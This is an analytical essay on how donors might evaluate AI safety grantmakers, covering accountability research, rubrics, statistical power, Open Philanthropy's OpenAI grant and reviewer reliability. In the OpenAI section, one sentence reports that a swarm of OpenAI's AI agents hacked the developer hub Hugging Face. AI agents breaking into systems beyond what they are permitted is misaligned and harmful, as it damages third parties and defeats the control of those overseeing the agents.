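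Judging people by results doesn't get rid of the paperwork either. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics blame American intelligence agencies for failing to predict events that may have been unpredictable, and attack them alternately for false alarms and missed threats. This encourages bureaucratic gestures instead of real reform. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, treat accountability as a balance between two errors, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. Funders of speculative research have good reason to fear sticking too closely to the rules, but a funder that lets its staff follow every enthusiasm will make the opposite error.

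For a long time, most researchers thought process accountability was clearly better than outcome accountability. They worried that people who had to answer for results would become anxious, think less carefully and keep investing in failing projects. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), whose subjects judged other people's attitudes, pointed out that outcome accountability motivates people to do well but doesn't show them how. They compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. De Langhe and colleagues (2011) were among the few who questioned the preference for process accountability. The title of another paper gives its result, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

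Most of these experiments took place in a single session, with tasks to which the experimenters knew the answers and for which good methods reliably gave good results. Subjects had little chance to learn from their mistakes. In AI safety grantmaking, however, nobody knows the best method and luck plays a large part. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

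### A ten-month test

The most relevant experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015, during the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Tetlock's research team, which was competing in the tournament, compared kinds of accountability among 1,850 forecasters. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and revise their probabilities until each question closed.

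All the forecasters in the main experiment took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting. The team then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Those in the outcome condition were accountable only for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Those in the process condition received a monthly score out of 100 for how they went about forecasting. Half of the score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half was based on ratings from fellow forecasters, about eleven on average, who judged each written explanation without seeing the writer's name or probability. The hybrid condition gave equal weight to accuracy and process. A separate group had no accountability.

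The team justified the process condition to its participants with the decision analysts' argument that a good score should not depend on luck. Those participants still forecast less accurately than the ones held accountable for accuracy.

| Condition | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often a reader changed a forecast after reading an explanation |
|---|---|---|
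| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| None | 0.41 | No figure |

The tournament's Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so on a yes-or-no question it is twice as large as the version in the previous section. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.50. The bottom row is the least reliable because the team recruited that group separately and gave it no training. Training does not seem to explain the gap, though, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy did about as well as trained ones.

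The difference between the process and outcome conditions was much smaller for individual forecasters than for group averages, and on one of the two measures it could have been due to chance. The two conditions also did about equally well on questions that opened early in the season, and the outcome condition did better only on later ones. The team thinks that people held accountable for accuracy were freer to experiment and find out what worked, while a pure process system may have made people feel too safe to look beyond the rules.

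Rewarding people for following the guidelines did not seem to make them good forecasters. The guidelines were sound, since forecasters who reported using them more were more accurate in every condition. Simple cheating is also an unlikely explanation, because the participants did not know exactly which habits counted towards their scores.

Process accountability spread knowledge best, because readers were most likely to change their own forecasts after reading explanations from the process condition, with the hybrid condition close behind. When readers changed a forecast, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever condition the writer was in. The process group's explanations therefore persuaded more readers but did not help each of those readers more. This is a reason for funders to be careful with unusually convincing rationales.

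In the experiment's outcome condition, forecasters answered for the accuracy of their probabilities, so someone who gave a 15% chance to an event that didn't happen got a good score. The experiment therefore doesn't support judging grantmakers by whether their grants succeed. The closest equivalent to this condition in grantmaking is Open Philanthropy's table of predictions. The process condition resembles grading only the write-up, and the hybrid resembles a process audit that grades the reasoning and also scores the predictions. For individual forecasters, the team found no significant difference in accuracy between the hybrid and outcome conditions, and the hybrid's explanations were nearly as persuasive as those from the process condition. On this evidence, a funder should worry about grading write-ups alone but be fairly comfortable grading them together with forecasts.

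How far the result applies to grantmaking is uncertain. The forecasters learned the answers to about three of their questions a month, which gave them plenty of chances to correct themselves. The team says it doesn't know whether outcome accountability would do as well where people get less feedback, and a grantmaker waiting two years for a project to finish gets very little. The team also had only one chance to design each condition. Better guidelines, or more detailed comments on each forecaster's reasoning, might have closed the gap.

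### The dispute over rubrics

A funder could try to control bias by fixing its criteria before it reads any applications. In June 2025, the former head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that had just closed for lack of money, claimed that the main AI safety funders applied no formal criteria to most applications for work on AI governance. His criticism covered the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. He sent it to them a week before publishing it. Some corrected details, but he thought the corrections didn't affect his main point.

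His model was the system he had used for five years to referee grants for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Each application received points under a written *rubric*, which listed the criteria and how to earn points for each. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance, and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. For results that could not be counted, the rubric gave a detailed description and independent judges decided whether an applicant had met it. The scores were public, so applicants could see why they had won or lost.

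When Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP, it praised the group's thinking on policy but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", without saying how it had assessed them or how CAIP compared with other groups. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard refusal. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average passes a threshold, but no written rule defines what earns a 3. One manager had once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe, they would avert per dollar. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement.

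The critic argued that CAIP was rejected because most of these grantmakers had been researchers and had friends who still were, so they felt more comfortable funding research than political advocacy. He said that without written criteria, neither they nor anyone else could notice this. He had an obvious interest in the matter and offered no evidence that funders with rubrics choose better projects. CAIP may also have been a poor grant. But the effect he described is much like the one in the filmed interview, where liking the teacher changed people's ratings without their knowledge.

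Karnofsky's essay contains the best argument against using a points system with independent judges, but also an admission that supports using one. He wrote that he was friends with people who shared his interest in effective giving, and lived with some of them. If he had asked his friends to stay out of grant decisions, he would have lost some of the advice he valued most, and in hits-based giving the few best projects may account for most of the good. He preferred to disclose the relationships to decision-makers, look hard for counterarguments, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise between many views is usually reasonable but seldom leads to an extraordinary success. A points system with independent judges produces this kind of compromise.

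Rubrics suit homelessness services because the applicants do similar work and an inspector can count the flats. But AI safety funders have to compare applicants as different as a mathematician, a lobbyist and a summer school. Scoring track record would have counted against the student side project that became MATS. One grantmaker objected that if funders gave points for meetings with politicians, advocacy groups could arrange more meetings with junior staff who have no influence. The critic replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. That would help, but it would bring back the personal judgement that the rubric was supposed to control. A reviewer who likes an applicant may give her higher marks under every heading, just as the students who liked the teacher also liked his accent.

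The two sides are closer than they sound, because the critic wanted grantmakers to add up the points but ignore the total if they still disagreed with it, and write down why. Those exceptions would be the most useful files for an auditor. If grants made against the rubric met their predictions as often as the others and included more of the large successes, the funder would have evidence for trusting its staff's discretion. Evidence that these grants went mainly to friends of the staff would support the critic. He thought such a system would cost a funder about half a percent of the money it gives away.

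### Fairness to applicants

Judging grants by their written reasons favours applicants who are easy to write about. A grantmaker can quickly make a strong case for someone who went through a well-known training programme, has worked with two researchers the reviewer respects, and describes her plan in the field's usual vocabulary. For an equally able applicant in Jakarta, whose referees nobody in San Francisco knows, the grantmaker would have to investigate longer and would still have a weaker case. Habryka's grant to Alex Turner, for example, relied heavily on endorsements from researchers Habryka trusted. That was an honest and sensible reason, but only applicants who know such researchers can offer it.

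Informal systems favour insiders too. When CAIP's former head asked a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund about its criteria, the manager said his thoughts on grantmaking were scattered across many comments on two internet forums and would be a pain to put together. People who have read those forums for years already know roughly what he wants. Published criteria would help outsiders catch up, as long as the application didn't reward the most polished answers. An auditor can reduce the advantage of polished writing by grading the claims in a file, such as whether the applicant had finished a similar project before, and ignoring how well the grantmaker expressed them. Different auditors may not agree on those grades, however.

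Publishing an audit can also harm grantees unfairly. The evaluator who looked up the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees in 2021 kept most of his notes private, partly because he thought that most of those who failed had taken a risky bet with a high expected value and had done nothing wrong. He later discovered that some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done unpublished or hard-to-find work. A mistaken verdict would have done far more harm to a young researcher than to the fund. A funder could ask grantees for permission to publish, and at least one said publicly that he was happy for his review to appear. But people whose projects went badly will be less likely to agree.

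Publishing the reasons for grant decisions can hurt applicants, even though a process audit grades the grantmaker and so should be gentler on them than a review of results. A reviewer can report that a failed project was a good bet, which may even help the person who ran it, but many of the reasons in a grant file are about the applicant. "She has never managed anyone, and one referee found her difficult" is a relevant doubt, and a grantmaker who expects it to be published will either leave it out or hurt someone by including it. Reviewers could keep the files private and publish only totals, such as the share of factual claims that held up. The public would then have to trust whoever read the files. If a report also describes a striking example, people may still guess whom it is about in a field with a few hundred grants a year.

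Rejected applicants benefit least from written reasons. Most audits start from the grants a funder made, so they miss the reasons for rejections. The applicants rarely learn those reasons either, though they are best placed to spot a mistake. If a grantmaker turned down a project because it believed another funder was about to pay for it, the applicant could point out that no such funder existed.

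## Which gives an answer sooner, results or recorded predictions

A donor with money to give in spring 2027 could compare grantmakers by how many of their projects succeed or by how many of their recorded predictions come true. Both methods need enough cases to separate skill from luck, a number she can calculate with standard statistical formulas.

### Counting successful grants

Suppose that one funder's grants succeed 10% of the time and another's 5%. The donor accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good funders, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give an approximate formula for the number of cases in each group:

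n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two success rates and m is their average, and the constants 1.96 and 0.842 reflect the donor's two choices. With a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and m = 0.075, the calculation runs as follows:

- The first term is 1.96 × √0.13875, or 0.730.
- The second term is 0.842 × √0.1375, or 0.312.
- Their sum is 1.042, and its square is 1.086.
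- Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 435 grants per funder.

At 20 grants a year, each funder would need nearly 22 years to make that many, and the last ones would take a few more years to show results. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* (Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch, 2007) gives 433 for the same two percentages, in an example about repeat operations on broken ankles. Its figure differs from the one here because of rounding.

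Small differences take much longer to detect. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. Telling a 10% success rate from a 7.5% one requires about 2,000 grants per funder, which would take a century.

A large funder could reach 435 grants sooner. At its 2025 rate of over 200 technical AI safety grants a year, Coefficient Giving would pass that number in little over two years. But many people share those decisions, so the donor could learn little about any one grantmaker from the total, and would need a second funder of similar size for comparison.

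A donor who has to choose one of the two funders might accept weaker evidence. After five years, or 100 grants each, the funder with the 10% success rate would have more successes than the other about 89% of the time. That could be enough if all successes were worth the same.

### When a few grants do most of the good

In hits-based giving, successes differ enormously in value. Payoffs are *heavy-tailed* when rare, very large values account for much of the total, as they do for the invented funder below.

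| Value of the grant | Share of grants | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The average grant is worth 0.3, and a third of that comes from the one grant in a thousand that is worth 100. A run of 435 grants has a 65% chance (0.999 to the power 435) of including none of these, and the observed average will then usually be about 0.2. A single such grant adds 100 ÷ 435, or 0.23, which more than doubles the average. A donor comparing the two records would probably think the funders differed greatly in quality.

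Suppose that a second funder is half as likely to reach each level, so that its average grant is worth 0.15. The number of grants needed to tell the two averages apart depends on the variance, a measure of how widely the values are spread. For the first funder, the average squared value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,000, or 11.1. Subtracting 0.3² gives a variance of 11.01. The same calculation gives 5.53 for the second funder. The sample size is then

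(1.96 + 0.842)² × (11.01 + 5.53) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 5,800 grants per funder

At 20 grants a year, this takes about 290 years. The formula is rough for payoffs as uneven as these, but even with a better one the wait would be longer than a career.

The table may also leave out the most important grants. If one grant in 10,000 were worth 1,000, it would add another 0.1 to the average. A funder making 20 grants a year would make such a grant about once in 500 years, so the expected value of a speculative portfolio can depend on successes that nobody has observed.

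Coefficient Giving accepts that it will learn slowly from hits-based grants. Alexander Berger writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their potential upside can more than make up for the lack of learning and adjustment over time. This may be right for a funder that already trusts its own judgement, but it doesn't help a donor decide whose judgement to trust.

### Counting predictions that come true

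Recorded predictions can expose serious overconfidence quickly. Suppose a grantmaker makes 12 predictions with 90% confidence, and a reviewer decides to object if four or more fail. The binomial formula gives the exact chance of each number of failures, assuming the predictions are independent.

| Failures out of 12 | If 90% come true | If only 60% come true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 1.7% |
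| 2 | 23.0% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| 4 or more | 2.6% | 77.5% |

The reviewer would wrongly object to a well-calibrated grantmaker 2.6% of the time and catch the overconfident one 77.5% of the time. This falls just short of the standard for the grants, which allowed a 2.5% chance of error in each direction and required 80% power. Sixteen predictions meet that standard if the reviewer objects when five or more fail, with a 1.7% chance of a false alarm and an 83% chance of catching the overconfident grantmaker.

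Milder overconfidence takes more predictions to detect. To show that predictions made at 80% confidence come true only 70% of the time, a reviewer needs 144 of them and should object if 39 or more fail. The exact chance of wrongly objecting to well-calibrated predictions is then 2.5%, and the chance of detecting the overconfidence is 80%.

These figures treat each prediction as independent evidence, but predictions about the same grant tend to fail together. If the researcher with the $150,000 grant falls ill, she may hire nobody, start late and publish nothing. The usual correction divides the number of predictions by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of predictions per grant and r is the correlation between predictions about the same grant. With five per grant and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so 100 predictions provide as much evidence as about 45 independent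 ones. The 0.3 is a guess, and a funder would have to estimate the correlation from its own files.

Predictions about different grants can also fail together, for example if a stock market crash cuts funding across the field. If every pair of predictions had a correlation of 0.02, ten thousand of them would provide less information than 50 independent ones.

A reviewer testing the 80% predictions can't use those made at 30%. The next table assumes that two of each grant's five predictions were made at the probability being tested, so the divisor is 1.3.

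| What the donor wants to find out | Evidence needed | Time at 20 grants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one funder succeeds 10% of the time and another 5% | 435 grants each | 22 years |
| Whether a funder that claims a 10% success rate really has 5% | About 240 grants | 12 years |
| Whether predictions made at 80% come true only 70% of the time | 188 predictions, from 94 grants | Nearly 5 years |
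| Whether predictions made at 90% come true only 60% of the time | 21 predictions, from 11 grants | About 7 months |

All these times leave out the wait for results or deadlines, which is usually shorter for predictions. To pool predictions made at different probabilities, a reviewer can add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. This uses every prediction in the file, but overconfidence about some events may cancel out excessive caution about others.

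The table overstates the advantage of predictions because it tests them for larger gaps than it does results. Showing that predictions made with 80% confidence come true only 75% of the time would take about 530 independent predictions, more than the 435 grants in the first row. Predictions are faster because a grantmaker can make several per grant, they come due earlier, and bad forecasters are often wrong by a lot. Predictions can quickly identify a badly overconfident grantmaker, but using them to rank two good ones takes a long time.

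### Milestones are not impact

The predictions that come due soonest are mostly about milestones, such as hiring an engineer or publishing a paper. A grantmaker could forecast these perfectly and still fund research that nobody uses. Her record would show that she can predict what her grantees will do over the next year, but not whether their work will make AI safer, which is what the donor wanted to know.

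How strongly a milestone is evidence of impact depends on how often failed projects reach it too. Suppose 10% of projects eventually succeed, and that 90% of those publish on time, as do 70% of the rest. Of 1,000 projects, 90 successful and 630 unsuccessful ones would publish on time, so a project that does has a 90 ÷ 720, or 12.5%, chance of success. Publishing on time therefore raises the estimate by only 2.5 percentage points. Missing the deadline is more informative, because it lowers the estimate to 3.6%.

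A funder could ask for predictions closer to impact, such as a 20% chance that a leading AI company will use the method within five years, but then the funder has to wait five years for the answer. It also can't assume that someone who forecasts next year's hiring well can forecast the next decade.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how accurately people forecast ten or more years ahead, and learned very little from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Most forecasts had no probabilities, and even in the best-known exercises, nobody involved seems to have checked later whether the forecasts were right. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study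 of old forecasts, which ran into some of the same problems.

Tetlock's forecasting research came closest to what Muehlhauser wanted. Most questions in the tournament that Tetlock's team entered looked one to six months ahead. An earlier project had asked experts about events up to 25 years away, but when Tetlock published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy had declined towards chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Tetlock and colleagues published more results on the longer forecasts in 2023, so the gap in the evidence may now be smaller.

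Muehlhauser admitted that many of Open Philanthropy's own predictions were also too imprecise to judge, often because what mattered most for a grant was nearly impossible to state precisely. So a funder that keeps only the predictions it can score may leave out the ones it cares about most.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI later became one of the most powerful AI companies in the world. Nine years after the grant, people still disagree about whether it did good or harm.

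According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended less on the money than on a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The table shows grades for the main reasons, on the same scale as the Long-Term Future Fund's grants.

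| Open Philanthropy's reason | What outsiders can check now | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was one of the two organisations that best combined advanced research, top researchers and an explicit aim of building transformative AI | It became a leading AI company | Held |
| OpenAI had large sources of money besides this grant | Other donors had pledged about $1 billion | Held |
| Its leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values | People who worked with them disagree | Untestable |
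| The partnership would help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance | Karnofsky joined the board, but what he changed there is confidential | Untestable |
| Close involvement would teach Open Philanthropy about the field | Its staff could say | No grade |

The two reasons that held up were easy to check within a few years, but people without access to the boardroom still can't check the decisive one. Even the second of these two needs a qualification, because pledges aren't cash. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of about $32 million. The $10 million a year was about 1% of the pledges but nearly a third of OpenAI's spending.

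A process audit could have found other things to question in 2017. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of these advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, but an auditor would still want to know what advisers with no connection to OpenAI had said. The published summary also doesn't discuss whether the grant could speed up the development of dangerous AI, which later became the critics' main complaint.

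At least one critic objected before anyone could know the result, so hindsight can't have influenced him. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that a board seat for 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment was suspiciously cheap, so OpenAI must be getting something other than money. He thought it was getting an endorsement, which would lead other people worried about AI risk to support OpenAI too. Readers replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had little need for an endorsement. Hoffman offered no direct evidence that it needed one.

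Supporters separate the effect of the grant from the effect of OpenAI. In 2023, Karnofsky told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. Dustin Moskovitz, a main donor behind the grant, wrote that it was virtually certain OpenAI would have started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money again sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. He hoped the grant had slowed AI development slightly, though he acknowledged that a board member's effect is hard to establish.

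*Stephen Fowler's Shortform* later argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety and that Open Philanthropy should have expected this, because private companies rarely turn down huge profits. As evidence that the partnership had achieved little, it cited the board's failure to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days of his dismissal in November 2023. Another participant replied that betting markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out, and that if he had, nobody would call the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. This is Annie Duke's argument about the intercepted pass. It answers the criticism based on Altman's return, but not the claim that Open Philanthropy should have expected OpenAI to neglect safety for profit.

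More recent events haven't settled the matter. Smith reports that after a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents hacked the developer hub Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood is an AI safety group that Coefficient Giving had helped to start. A supporter could cite this as a sign that early AI safety grants were wise, while a critic could cite it as a sign that this one was not.

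The grant to OpenAI would look like an extraordinary success by the startup arithmetic that Manifund applied to Timaeus. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit kept a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. According to Forbes India, neither Tuna and Moskovitz nor their foundation owns a stake, so they gained nothing from this. But a grantee's growth shows only how influential it became, and a very influential organisation can do great harm as well as great good. If the one grant in a thousand in the earlier example did 100 units of harm instead of good, the funder's average would fall from 0.3 to 0.1.

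Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether its partnership with OpenAI had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and to do a fuller review after three years. It published no probabilities. It could have recorded, for example, a 60% chance that OpenAI would adopt at least two of Karnofsky's proposals on safety or governance by March 2020. Someone with access to the board's papers could have scored that prediction confidentially, three years before Karnofsky debated OpenAI's overall effect with Patel.

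## Whether reasoning can be graded consistently, and whether good grades predict good results

A grantmaker can't turn every reason in a file into a prediction that somebody can score. When Open Philanthropy relied on its technical advisers to choose OpenAI, for example, no later event could show whether it had questioned them hard enough. A reviewer has to read the file and grade reasons like this one. The grade is fair only if another careful reviewer would have given a similar one, and it helps a donor choose a grantmaker only if grantmakers with good grades go on to pick better projects.

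### Grading intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have a detailed system for grading written reasoning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the agencies' mistakes about Iraq's weapons, Congress passed reforms that led to a set of standards called Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under the directive, analysts should describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. A good grant rationale would do much the same.

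In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who apply these standards give the same report the same grade. They recruited 15 doctoral students and graduates, mostly from the humanities, with experience marking essays. The group spent two hours grading sample reports and discussing their differences. Each then graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, alone and in random order.

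The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the reports:

ICC = variance between reports ÷ (variance between reports + all other variance)

The rest of the variance comes from strict and lenient graders, different readings of the criteria, and anything else that makes two people mark the same report differently. An ICC of 1 means all graders give each report the same mark, and an ICC of 0 means the grades contain no information about which report is better.

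For a single grader, the ICC was 0.37, which is poor by the usual convention. Averaging several people's grades helped, because one person's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. The ICC rose to 0.61 for an average of three graders, 0.77 for six and 0.90 for all fifteen. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts this kind of improvement. If one grader has a reliability of r, the average of n graders has a reliability of

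n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.37 and n = 3, this gives 0.64, close to what the researchers found.

These reports were easier to grade than most grant files because each problem came with all the information needed to solve it. The graders didn't have to guess what an analyst had learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call. Reviewers who know AI safety might agree more than humanities graduates grading reports about fictional spies, but they would also have more to disagree about.

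The graders complained that the rubric encouraged box-ticking. One felt that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another pointed out that a report could get a high score for a clear message without answering the question. Analysts who explained a probability badly could score lower than if they had not explained it at all. A grantmaker who expected to be graded this way would have a reason to leave out a difficult estimate.

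A shorter rubric might be better. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the criterion about charts and other visual information, the figure for three graders rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as if they had doubled the number of graders.

### Reviewing research proposals

Research funders have studied agreement between reviewers for much longer. In the best-known recent experiment, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 real applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. Several reviewers read each application. The estimate of their agreement, using the same kind of statistic as the ICC, was zero. A proposal's score seemed to depend more on who read it than on the research it proposed.

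Elizabeth Pier said in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that each reviewer was very consistent in turning strengths and weaknesses into a score, but that different reviewers did it differently. Two people could therefore find the same three flaws in a grant file and give it different scores. A funder could limit this problem by asking graders to list the flaws and decide separately how much each one matters.

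However, NIH had funded all 25 applications, some of them after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that a result of zero is therefore not evidence that peer review is arbitrary. Suppose that differences in quality across the full range of proposals produce a variance of 60 and that disagreement between reviewers adds 40. The ICC is then 0.6. If a researcher keeps only the best proposals, the variance from quality might shrink to 5 while the disagreement stays at 40. The ICC then falls to 0.11, although the reviewers are as good as before, because the remaining proposals are harder to tell apart. Erosheva and colleagues add that when each proposal has only a few reviews, an estimate of zero can arise by chance. With 83 ratings in the NIH experiment, the true figure could have been as high as 0.14.

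When they analysed the full range of applications to NIH and another American review body, they found agreement above 0.6. But their summary of earlier research also lists three funders that included all applications, where the figures for a single reviewer ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. Reviewers can usually tell strong proposals from weak ones, but one reviewer's score is still a rough measure of a proposal's quality.

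A process audit has the same difficulty if it covers only grants the funder made, because they have all passed one test already. Graders may disagree about nearly all of these grants and still be able to spot a bad decision. The funder could check whether they can by including some rejected applications, or a few old files that everyone agrees were badly reasoned.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment that also included weaker proposals. It used 48 NIH proposals, half of them in an early version that NIH had turned down. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three, and every proposal had at least 21 reviews. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. The proposals still covered only the middle and top of the quality range, since NIH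 eventually funded a version of each.

The most recent figures are in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. The table compares the three sets of results, with missing values calculated using the Spearman–Brown formula. The last column uses 0.75 as the standard for good reliability.

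| What people graded | One grader | Average of three | Graders needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports (Marcoci and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 6 |
| Proposals to Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 8 to 14 |
| NIH proposals (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 36 |

The first row is the most encouraging and the only one in which people graded reasoning. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how important the research will be, while graders of a report can check whether it discusses alternatives. The comparison is rough, though, because the reports probably varied more in quality than the proposals.

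*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a large European Union research programme, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. But close agreement does not always make scores useful. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores and also the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together that even small differences could change the order. Similarly, if graders give every rationale a 5 or a 6 out of 7, their scores will be close, but the funder will learn little about which grantmaker reasons best.

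Reviewers also agree more about bad proposals than about good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* examined whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold. They did so for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. If the same is true of grant files, an audit could identify a grantmaker who skipped a basic check, such as calling the relevant ministry, but could not reliably rank two careful grantmakers.

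### Why discussion can mislead

Graders who disagree could meet and settle on a mark. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report what happened when researchers set up four panels to review NIH applications. They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement between people with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

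A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative score means less. The usual standard for a reliable measure is 0.8.

Agreement among individual reviewers (alpha) was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it rose to 0.67 within each panel but was −0.05 between panels, so another panel could easily have reached a different verdict on the same application. People in a meeting may adopt the view of whoever speaks first or sounds most certain. Across the four meetings, reviewers spent about 31 minutes discussing what scores to give and what they should mean. Members' scores moved closer together on the panels that did more of this, although four panels are too few to show much.

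A funder that saw only the panel's final grade would not know how much the panelists had disagreed. It would do better to collect each person's grade before the meeting and average those. The discussion could still help correct mistakes, such as a grader missing a page.

### Getting steadier grades

In the Norwegian data, a few harsh reviewers seem to account for little of the disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the scores for each reviewer's usual strictness or leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Specialists disagreed more than other reviewers did, perhaps because they noticed more things to argue about. Reviewers with greater responsibility for an application disagreed slightly less.

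Training may not help much either. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of the medical literature that found only ten controlled trials of training for peer reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method worked. They expect clear criteria and examples of what each mark means to help more, though they think the gains would still be small.

Asking people to rank files might also help. In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, the reliability of reviewers' judgements was 0.54 when they scored applications and 0.59 when they ranked them. In a second phase, after about two thirds of the applicants had dropped out, the figures were 0.25 and 0.38. Reviewers in the study had given tied scores to nearly a third of their applications, and ranking forced them to choose between these. But ranks don't show whether a grantmaker's best file is good or merely better than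 the others.

Standards can also drift while one person grades a set of files. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in a weekend AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. Although he had copied out the rubric, prepared questions for each criterion and written a sentence to justify each score, his average mark for presentation rose from 2.50 out of 5 for the first four reports he judged to 3.25 for the last four. The later reports may have been clearer, but when he reread the first four, he decided he had judged two of them too harshly. A funder can give each grader the files in a different order, so that the same grantmaker's files do not always come last.

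The organisers of that competition expected each report to take 20 to 30 minutes, including written feedback. At 25 minutes a file, six graders would need a combined 500 hours to each grade the same 200 grants. But a donor choosing a grantmaker needs only a reliable average for each grantmaker, rather than a reliable grade for every grant, and errors in the grades for different files tend to cancel out in the average.

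Suppose, for illustration, that individual grades have a total variance of 100. Of this, 10 comes from lasting differences between grantmakers, 27 from differences between one grantmaker's better and worse files, and 63 from disagreement between graders. If three graders read 20 of each grantmaker's files, the reliability of the average is

10 ÷ (10 + 27/20 + 63/60) = 0.81

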